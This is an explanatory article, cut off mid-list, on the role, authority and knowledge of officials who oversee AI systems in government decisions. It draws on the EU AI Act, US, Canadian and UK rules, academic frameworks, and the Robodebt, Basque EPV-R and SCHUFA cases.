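# The official in the loop: role, authority and knowledge in overseeing government AI systems

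## Government decisions made with AI and the official's place in them

Public authorities make large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as who gets a benefit, who receives asylum and which family a social worker visits. Many authorities now use AI systems in this work. Some systems decide by themselves, while others give an official a score, flag, summary or recommendation, and the official makes or approves the decision. People often call this official the human in the loop, and governments rely on this oversight as a safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls human oversight "one important control" over automated decisions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

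The output is whatever the official receives from the system. The deployer is the body that uses the system, usually a public authority in these cases. The provider is the company or office that developed it, and an authority that builds its own system can be both provider and deployer.

### One claim, from application to letter

In a hypothetical case, a woman who works irregular shifts in a hospital laundry applies online for help with her rent. She enters her income, her address and the names of the people she lives with, and uploads three payslips and a letter from her employer. Some weeks later she receives a letter granting or refusing the benefit. AI can be used at almost any point between the application and that letter. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is a useful list of those points because Canadian departments use it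 to work out which of their systems fall under federal rules.

The office first sorts the claims. The Canadian guide excludes software that checks whether a claimant has filled in every mandatory field, because that work is clerical. It also excludes software that routes her form by age or province under rules set in legislation, because applying those rules takes no judgment. The guide does cover a system that sorts claims by complexity using criteria it has defined itself. The claimant may never hear of this step, though it can determine how long she waits and how closely anyone reads her file.

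The system then scores the claim by comparing her declared income with payroll records and estimating the probability of fraud or error. Suppose her employer paid her in March for overtime she worked all winter. The payroll record shows one large payment, the system treats it as her normal monthly wage, and it flags the claim for possible undeclared income. The employer's letter explains the payment, but the system does not use the letter.

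An official with a long queue may skip the file and read a one-page summary written by a language model. If the summary includes the flag but omits the letter, the official sees the case as one of undeclared income from the first line. The Government of Canada puts a summary for an officer who determines eligibility in the same category as a score or a recommendation, but treats a summary of a news article for colleagues as out of scope.

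The system may also recommend refusal, and it may draft the refusal letter. The Canadian guide exempts drafting documents only where it has no effect on anyone's rights, privileges or interests. A draft that already contains the reasons for refusing a claim is hard to tell apart from a recommendation.

Last, the system can make the decision itself. An office might let it grant every claim that raises no flag and send only the flagged ones to officials. An official would then decide the laundry worker's claim, while the system would grant her neighbour's. In that office, the sorting step sets the order of work and also determines which claimants get a human decision.

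### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A human in the loop must make or approve each decision, like an official who must approve the refusal before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. In the rent office, this might be a supervisor who follows the day's automatic decisions on a screen and can suspend them. Humans are out of the loop if the system refuses the claim and sends the letter with nobody in a position to intervene. This is true even if the claimant can appeal to a person afterwards, because the decision has already taken effect.

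In decision support, a system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. The term describes the system's role, while "human in the loop" describes the person's. The flag, the summary and the recommended refusal are all decision support.

An override is an official's decision to depart from the output. The official who reads the employer's letter and grants the claim has overridden the recommendation. An auditor can calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the output. If officials depart from the recommendation in 40 claims out of 1,000, the agreement rate is 96%. The rate does not show whether those 40 overrides were right or whether there should have been 140. An override is a false alarm if the output was correct, as when the official believes the overtime explanation but the claimant did have a second income.

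Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. If the employer's letter is in the file and the official approves the refusal anyway because the system flagged the claim, that is automation bias. If the letter never reached the file, the approval is still a mistake, but it isn't automation bias, because the official had no available evidence against the flag.

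An anomaly is an output, or a pattern of outputs, that departs from how the system should behave. A single odd flag may be an anomaly, and a month in which the system flags every employee of the hospital laundry is one.

### What the EU AI Act requires of the system

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds providers and deployers directly, without national legislation to carry it over. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the fields in which a stand-alone system can count as high-risk, among them biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises them in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system that assesses people for a rent benefit belongs under essential services. (Data protection law separately limits decisions that a machine takes entirely alone, limits which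 the UK has begun to loosen, according to the law firm Freshfields.)

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026.

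The first item on the list is that overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. In the rent office, an official would need to learn that the income check wrongly counts back pay as monthly wages. Someone would also need a way to notice when flags are concentrated on one employer.

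Under point (b), the provider must enable people to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. The provision covers only awareness, not whether an aware official then resists the tendency. The drafters single out decision-support systems, which supply information or recommendations for human decisions.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools exist. Even a single number can be hard to interpret. A fraud score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of claims with that score prove fraudulent, or that the claim scored higher than 80% of other claims, hardly any of which may be fraudulent. An official who confuses the two will badly misjudge the claimant.

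Under point (d), the overseer must be able, in any particular situation, to decide against using the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For the rent official, that includes granting the flagged claim, as well as closing the summary and reading the file.

The fifth ability is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", using a "stop" button or something similar. The idea comes from machinery and fits a benefits office awkwardly. Stopping a claims system leaves people waiting for money, so a safe state would presumably require a way to keep payments going and handle new claims by hand. A caseworker is also unlikely to be the person who can stop the system, but Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural and does not require any one of them to have all five abilities.

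### What it requires of the authority

An override function is of little use if nobody has permission to use it. The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The provider is responsible for whether the system has an override function, while the public authority deploying it is responsible for whether the official is trained and competent to judge when to use it, has the power to depart from the recommendation, and gets enough support. Article 26 sets no staffing ratio, minimum time per case or required grade, and its third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

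Other parts of Article 26 surround the official with duties that belong to the institution:

- The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system's operation.
- It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- If it has reason to think that use under the instructions may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use.
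- It must inform people that they are subject to an Annex III system that makes or assists decisions about them.

One overseer is enough for most decisions, but Article 14(5) requires at least two for remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. If a camera system matches a passer-by with a person on a watchlist, the deployer may not take any action or decision based on that match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so a second person who merely countersigns does not meet the requirement.

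The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption is large, because public authorities have obvious reasons to use such a system in these fields. The wording indicates that the exemption must come from legislation, so a police force could not simply exempt itself. For police searches of recorded material, Article 26(10) also bars officers from taking a decision with adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

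### When the European duties begin

None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days before then the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus was signed on 8 July 2026, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed both Article 14 and Article 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems of Annex III, which include the rent system, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws of Annex I, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* confirms.

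Deadlines are later for systems already in use. Under Article 111(2), which *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the consolidated text, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So if the rent office installed its system in 2025 and doesn't significantly change the design, its officials may work without the guarantees of Articles 14 and 26 until then. For the large EU-wide IT systems covered by Annex X, which are used for borders, visas and asylum, the deadline is 31 December 2030 if their AI components were in place before 2 August 2027.

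### The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the rules for the federal government's own use of AI. The director of the Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. AI that meets this definition is high-impact whether or not there is a human in the loop. Decisions on federal benefits and the detection of benefit fraud are presumptively high-impact, though an official can rebut the presumption in writing, for instance by showing that the output is not really a principal basis for the decision. Agencies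 must test and monitor high-impact systems, train operators to interpret and act on the output, and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The instruction on oversight is brief, requiring agencies to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". Agencies had 365 days to document the practices, after which they must stop using AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risks or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The memorandum binds federal agencies but gives the public no rights, so a refused claimant cannot sue to enforce it.

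The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is also binding on Canada's federal departments, and a breach can lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. It covers more than the American memorandum does, since a system that only shows an officer a summary can fall under it. The human involvement it requires depends on the system's impact level, from I to IV. Under the directive's 2023 text, a system at Level I or II could decide without direct human involvement, while a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft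 for that amendment, proposed that humans at Levels III and IV review outputs "for accuracy and appropriateness" with power to override them, and that departments record the overrides and use them to find faults.

Departments determine a project's impact level with a questionnaire, and the May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still ties the extent of human involvement to the result. The risk questions carry up to 169 points and the mitigation questions up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points reduces its risk score by 15%. For example, a project with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text, this reduction allowed the system to make a decision alone that a human would otherwise have had to make.

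The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) sets out ten principles for departments and other public bodies, the fourth of which is "meaningful human control at the right stages". Under this principle, teams should monitor the system's behaviour, have humans validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced, and plan how to intervene. Where a system must respond instantly, as a chatbot does, and there is no time for review, teams should instead test it fully before launch, check it regularly once it is live, and give users a way to report problems and trigger a human review. The playbook is not binding, even where it uses the word "must", but it restates some duties that exist independently of it. For example, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments and certain other public bodies to publish information about the algorithmic tools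 they use in decision-making.

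## The jobs an official can be given, and what happens when the job is unclear

A rule can require an official in the loop without specifying the official's job. An agency could read the American memorandum's brief instruction on oversight as requiring someone to check every output or someone to answer complaints. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers rarely say which job they mean, and that nobody can then tell whether adding the person has achieved anything. Their illustrative list has nine jobs, which they call roles, and one person often fills several at once.

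### Nine roles

The most obvious role is correcting the system, and it comes in three kinds. In error correction, the official catches outputs that are factually wrong. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had no such check in cases that its MIDAS system handled alone. MIDAS flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, charged those who failed to answer, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those an official had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed, but they evidently let through many false accusations. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

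In situational correction, the official adjusts an output that follows the general rule but does not suit the person. Judges do this when they depart from sentencing guidelines because of mitigating facts that the guidelines leave out. In bias correction, the official counteracts an output that may fit the data but reflects a pattern society rejects. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black women than with White men, and Crootof and colleagues think this may be why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado want a person to verify the matches. A verifier can compare two faces but cannot tell from a single match how errors fall across groups, so correcting bias also requires data from many cases.

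A person in a resilience role stops the system or takes over when it fails. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a pilot who takes the controls from a faulty autopilot. The rent office would need staff who can assess and pay claims by hand when the software goes down, and those staff would need to keep in practice.

An official in a justificatory role gives reasons for decisions. A prisoner who is refused parole needs to know the grounds in order to accept or contest the refusal, and some systems cannot supply any. French administrative law requires the person in the loop to understand and explain the basis of the algorithm's recommendation. An official who explains a recommendation without understanding its basis is rationalising after the fact. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, so an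 official's involvement could make a decision more acceptable even if the reasons are poor.

The argument for dignitary roles is that a machine's judgment on a serious matter reduces a person to a data record. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges do, the defendant's dignity might be a reason to keep a judge at the centre of sentencing. In the strong version of this argument, a human's presence alone makes the decision more humane. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, the official protects the defendant's dignity by doing something, such as listening to the defendant's account.

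An official in an accountability role answers for the decision. The rent official who signs a refusal can be named in an appeal and asked to defend the decision. This is fair if the official had the power, information and time to decide otherwise.

A stand-in is proof that the authority has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not the person does anything. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop play this role now. London's councils may have some stand-ins. *Humans in the Loop*, by LOTI, an organisation that works with those councils on technology, describes a trend for councils to designate an officer as the "human-in-the-loop". In theory the officer guards against AI errors and keeps the system from counting as fully automated.

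Friction roles rely on people being slow. Compliance officers at Australia's welfare department used to review about 20,000 files a year for undeclared income. For the automated scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews over three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, according to the Royal Commission's overview (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The officers' pace had limited how many people the department could pursue, although nobody had employed them for that purpose.

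"Warm body" roles exist to preserve jobs. If the rent office kept its assessors because of an agreement with their union, they would fill this role just by being at work. Crootof and colleagues object when professionals present job protection as error correction, because this hides other remedies for errors, such as a more accurate system.

Finally, someone in an interface role helps the public deal with the system. For example, a clerk at an American Department of Motor Vehicles enters a driver's details and reports the result. If the driver asks for an exception, the clerk can only say that the computer does not allow it, though the driver may well believe that the clerk makes the decision.

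These roles have different requirements. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who gives reasons must understand how the system reached its output, but doesn't need to be able to change it. Someone who is there only to absorb blame needs neither that understanding nor the power to change the result. If an authority gives its officials an excellent explanation tool without the power to override the system, they can give reasons but can't correct errors.

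### Roles that demand opposite conduct

Suppose the rent authority asks one official both to check the fraud flag and to write the refusal letter. When checking, the official should look for evidence that the flag is wrong, such as the employer's letter about overtime. When writing the authority's reasons, the official should make the strongest case for refusal. More thorough checking makes the letter weaker, and any doubt the official records on the file will help the claimant on appeal.

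*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from hiring. A personnel manager must invite only the best candidates to interview and also check the ranking system for unfairness. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite lower-ranked candidates, the manager cannot do both jobs well.

The official's aims can also conflict with those of whoever chose the system. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service whose algorithm recommends training for job seekers. Politicians or managers choose the algorithm to serve a social aim, but officials across the country make the final decision about each person. If officials can override the algorithm freely, they can produce any pattern of decisions, and whoever chose it has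 no control over the result.

A strict limit on overrides may not help much. Suppose the system recommends training for 50 women and 50 men out of 1,000 job seekers, and officials may depart from 4% of its recommendations, or 40 cases. If they withdraw 20 places from women and give them to 20 other men, the women's share of places falls from 50% to 30%, yet the officials have still followed 96% of the recommendations. They may have had a good reason in each case, and may never have known that the programme was meant to help women.

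Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that the authority could prepare for this by choosing the algorithm with the best worst case. For each algorithm $A$, it would consider every pattern of decisions $\pi$ that its officials could produce with that algorithm, find the one that serves the social aim $F$ least well, and then choose the algorithm for which that lowest value is highest:

$$\max_{A}\ \min_{\pi \in \Pi(A)} F(\pi)$$

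Here $\Pi(A)$ is the set of patterns open to the officials. This protects the aim against the officials' choices but does not improve those choices. To improve them, Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend telling officials what the system is for and describing their role clearly. They note that much of the research on algorithmic decisions does not specify whether the human in the loop can influence the outcome.

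### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, set out what an official needs to perform an oversight role when the purpose is to reduce risk. They reach four conditions by argument rather than experiment, and present their account as one of several possible ones.

The overseer must have causal power, meaning "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. In the rent office, when an official grants a flagged claim, the money must go out. The legal power to decide is part of causal power, but it is not enough if the official has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as an override button that does not work or a right to object in an office that ignores objections by default.

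Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. The overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what risks it poses, how to intervene and what effect intervening would have. This knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is enough for the purpose.

Self-control is the overseer's ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. People lack it when they are severely short of sleep or when their work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

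Overseers have fitting intentions when they want to do the job properly, which here means reducing risks while giving due weight to other interests. An overseer who does not care about doing the job fails this condition, as does a racist who overrides a university admission system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An official who could not have known about an error, or could not have changed the result, is not morally responsible for it and was not an effective overseer. The official and the deployer may both be responsible for the same risk. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

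People's sense of their own position may follow a similar pattern. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants whose oversight ended in a drone crash felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash if they had not had a meaningful choice. This doesn't show that a real choice makes people better at preventing crashes.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts the four conditions in looser language. Causal power becomes a requirement that the system provide means to intervene and override, and epistemic access becomes access to relevant information. Fitting intentions keep their name. Self-control changes most, becoming "agency", an ability to override the system when appropriate. Elsewhere in the document, the EDPS describes officials who lack agency because they fear the consequences of overriding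 a system that turns out to have been right.

This makes the condition depend on the official's workplace rather than the official's state of mind. An exhausted official with a supportive manager has agency in the EDPS's sense but lacks self-control in the original sense, while a well-rested official with a vindictive manager has self-control but lacks agency. The original paper does recognise that a workplace can discourage overriding, but it lists this under intentions, noting that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. The EDPS's wording usefully draws attention to the employer, who can do something about fear. However, "agency" now largely repeats the demand for a means of overriding, and the list no longer includes attention and fatigue, although the EDPS discusses workload separately.

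### Why an unstated role weakens oversight

Each of these conditions refers to a task, because knowledge has to be sufficient for some purpose and intentions have to fit some role. If the authority has never said what the official's job is, nobody can check whether the official meets them. The argument that leaving the job undefined does practical harm has four premises.

Different errors need different checks. An official can find a wrong income figure by reading payslips, but would need months of statistics to find a bias against one employer's staff, and legal advice to find out that the calculation itself is unlawful. Nobody can do all of this for every file in a long queue.

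An official who has been told only to "review" the output has to guess which errors to look for. One may check the arithmetic and assume that policy staff have dealt with fairness, while another may look for hardship and trust the arithmetic. Both readings are reasonable, but errors that neither official looks for will be missed. The EDPS reports that operators are often unsure whether they are expected, or even permitted, to challenge an output. LOTI adds that if a council has not defined the role, it cannot hold the officer to any expectations.

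The third premise is that other people take less care because the official is there. Developers may test less if they expect officials to catch what they miss, while officials trust the output because they assume the developers tested it. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect thorough testing for this reason. LOTI warns that councils may adopt riskier systems because an officer is supposedly watching, a danger it describes using the researcher Ben Green's phrase "a false sense of security". If so, adding a person could leave claimants worse off than they would be under a system everyone knew was unsupervised.

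The last premise is that once the harm comes to light, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the decision. The researcher M.C. Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Crootof and colleagues explain that in a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and deployed it. Elish and Tim Hwang use a related term, "liability sponge", for the person in the loop who absorbs legal and moral liability.

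Crootof and colleagues illustrate the misplaced blame with the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another vessel, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards, and the crew lost track of which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system for its destroyers. An undefined job makes such blame easier to assign, because after a disaster almost any failure can look like something the official should have caught. It also slows repairs, because an authority that has found someone to blame has less reason to examine the system.

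The premise that different errors need different checks is close to common sense and needs little evidence. Whether institutions relax and whether front-line staff get the blame are questions of fact that need more evidence, and a pattern seen in crashes may not carry over to a benefits office.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the best-documented failure of an automated benefits system, used simple arithmetic. The Department of Human Services obtained each person's yearly earnings from the tax office and compared them with what the person had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, which could be a whole financial year.

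A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The tax office has a figure of A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 in each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and truthfully said so. The system would treat the person as having been overpaid in those fortnights, and the department could add a 10% penalty. The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. The department stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019. The government eventually reimbursed A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

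The EDPS uses Robodebt as an example of unfitting intentions. It says staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices and had the theoretical power to override them, but performance targets led many to process notices without proper review. The Royal Commission's report instead describes a scheme that aimed to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under the new scheme, the department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters and told compliance officers to direct people to the website. The online version, which the department rolled out fully in September 2016, involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to a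 passage quoted in AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

Services Australia, which now runs these payments, lists several versions of the scheme between 2015 and 2019, starting with a manual one, so staff handled more of the work in some periods than in others. But even the manual version of 2015 relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt if the person did not respond.

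A former employee told the Royal Commission that colleagues had noticed "from day one" that averaging did not record earnings accurately (Riotact, 2023). Another, a Mr Baker, testified that staff had no training in reviewing averaged debts and that managers answered every concern by saying the system was working as intended (The QLDR, *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*). In January 2017, a whistle-blower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. A media statement dismissed these claims as incorrect, but the department later introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

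In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, these employees had good epistemic access but very little causal power. They were forbidden to look at the evidence, so they needed permission to look at it. Ethical training and better targets might have helped if the EDPS had been right that staff could override the debts but lacked the right intentions.

The argument about unstated roles does not fit the online version, because the department had removed most of the official's job and gave clear instructions about what remained. None of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) requires an official to approve each automated decision, although Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarised the report's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The recommendations on automation call for a clear path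 to review, plain explanations, published business rules and algorithms, and a body to monitor and audit such systems. Two others ask the agency to consult its frontline staff on new programmes and to respond to their feedback.

The case better supports the premise that each layer relies on another. The proposal that went to Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed, although lawyers in the Department of Social Services had raised doubts about averaging. Managers assured frontline staff that the scheme was legal. The tax office supplied the data without taking specific steps to check that every use was lawful under social security law. Beyond this misplaced trust, the Royal Commission found dishonesty, including hiding legal advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, and a well-defined role for frontline staff would not have prevented that.

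Robodebt does not fit the moral crumple zone neatly either. The formal blame went to two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who breached the public service's code of conduct 12 and 13 times respectively, according to findings reported by SBS. Because no official was near the decision, recipients absorbed the blame in the scheme's early years. They had to disprove debts going back as far as five years, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

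### The Basque violence risk tool

The EPV-R is a tool for assessing the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. It was designed to help police officers in the Basque Country, and the region later introduced it in the courts to assist judges. The EDPS, relying on another source and giving no figures, reports that police officers and judges often lacked the training to interpret the tool's results and were uncertain how to use the scores in their decisions. They sometimes followed its recommendations without critically evaluating them.

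This case fits the argument about unclear roles better than Robodebt does, because the tool moved from police officers to judges, whose job is different. A police officer may need to decide quickly how to protect someone, and can reasonably treat a high score as a reason for caution. A judge has to weigh the score against other evidence, hear the accused and give reasons for restricting that person's liberty. Training could teach both what a high score means, but the judge would still not know whether to treat the score as evidence, as a prompt to ask more questions or as a recommendation to follow unless there is a reason to reject it. Somebody has to decide that, and if nobody does, the easiest course is to follow the score.

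The case shows how an unclear role could lead to uncritical use, but the evidence is thin and does not establish how often it did. The EDPS does not report how many cases went wrong, or whether judges with clearer instructions did better.

### Does vagueness protect discretion?

Some defenders of frontline work would rather leave the role vague. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers inevitably use discretion, because the situations they face are too varied for rules to cover. A caseworker given a precise list of errors to catch could end up checking only for those. One whose only task is to verify income has no reason to ask why a claimant has moved house three times in a year, and might miss that the claimant is fleeing a violent partner.

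That is a good argument against a closed list of roles, but a weaker reason to leave an official's role unstated. Fitting a general rule to unusual circumstances is one of the nine roles, situational correction, so an authority can assign it openly and give officials the time it takes. Officials with no stated role have little to point to when a manager tells them to stop looking into individual circumstances. Discretion also has drawbacks that are harder to see when the role is vague. In the training example, officials changed who benefited from a public programme, though nobody had decided that they should. If the authority tells officials the programme's aim, they can still depart from a recommendation, and they will know what they are giving up by doing so.

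The four conditions are vague in a different way. Sterz and colleagues leave "sufficient" and "fitting" open on purpose, because a rent official needs a different amount of knowledge from someone supervising a factory robot. They expect the meaning of those words to depend on the setting, and no one can work it out unless someone has described the job.

### Are bad incentives the real cause?

A more serious objection is that officials generally know what they ought to do, but their employers reward something else. The Royal Commission into Robodebt found that those who made decisions about the scheme measured its success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. ANU Policy Brief's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform* points to senior public servants who were too responsive to ministers' wishes. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research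 Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. According to the EDPS's summary, participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness, whether or not the company had stated those interests.

The objection is largely right about Robodebt. The department wanted fewer officers involved and more debts recovered, so a clearer description of the compliance officer's job would have achieved little. For the EPV-R, however, the EDPS attributes the problems to poor training and unclear guidance and does not mention targets. Judges could be unsure how to use the score even when they had no stake in it.

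The two causes also interact. If an authority hasn't said which errors an official should catch, completing files can become the job by default, because completed files are easy to count. A stated role gives managers something else to measure, such as how many wrong refusals the official found, though they may choose not to. Crootof and colleagues propose incentives to get the role stated. Makers or users of a system who describe the human's role and defend that description well could receive lighter scrutiny. Those who refuse, or who describe it inaccurately, could face fines or a presumption of bad faith in court.

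## When human involvement is real and when it is a formality

Even when an authority defines an official's role carefully, the official may still approve whatever the system produces. This matters legally because some safeguards apply only to decisions that no person has really made. Human involvement is meaningful when it is substantial enough for the decision to count as a person's rather than a machine's.

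### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although it is worded as a right, it works as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

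Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it does not explain how much a person must do to take a decision outside it. If any signature were enough, the rent office could escape the ban by employing someone to sign. Regulators have had to work out what is required. For example, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), draws on guidelines, scientific literature, court decisions and the experience of the authority's own staff.

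The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had by then closed one way around the ban. Its 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data it held. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

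The CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused consumers whose scores were too low. The CJEU worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its method to the woman, and the bank could not do so because it generally did not have the information. A score that lenders rely on this heavily is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

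Suppose a separate agency calculates the fraud score for the rent office, and officials refuse nearly everyone who scores above 0.8. By the same reasoning, the agency has made a decision about the laundry worker before any official opens her file. Scoring may still continue under a new statute, since national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose. The judgment applies less clearly if the office calculates its own score, because the office then has all the information. The issue in that case is whether its officials' review is more than a formality.

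The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The judges also did not have to examine how the banks reached their refusals, because the German court had assumed in its question that the banks drew strongly on the score. A bank that studied every file and found the scores accurate might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics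 or behaviour, and the rent office's fraud score is an example.

Article 22B keeps a restriction close to the old ban for sensitive data, such as health records. A significant decision that uses such data may be solely automated only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law provides for it and there is a substantial public interest. Most other significant decisions can now be automated if the authority applies the safeguards in Article 22C. The authority must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

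The Act does not define "meaningful". The regulator's reading is in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft of 31 March that is meant to inform a statutory code of practice. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, picks out four requirements. The official must:

- review the decision while it can still be changed;
- be able to alter the outcome;
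- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
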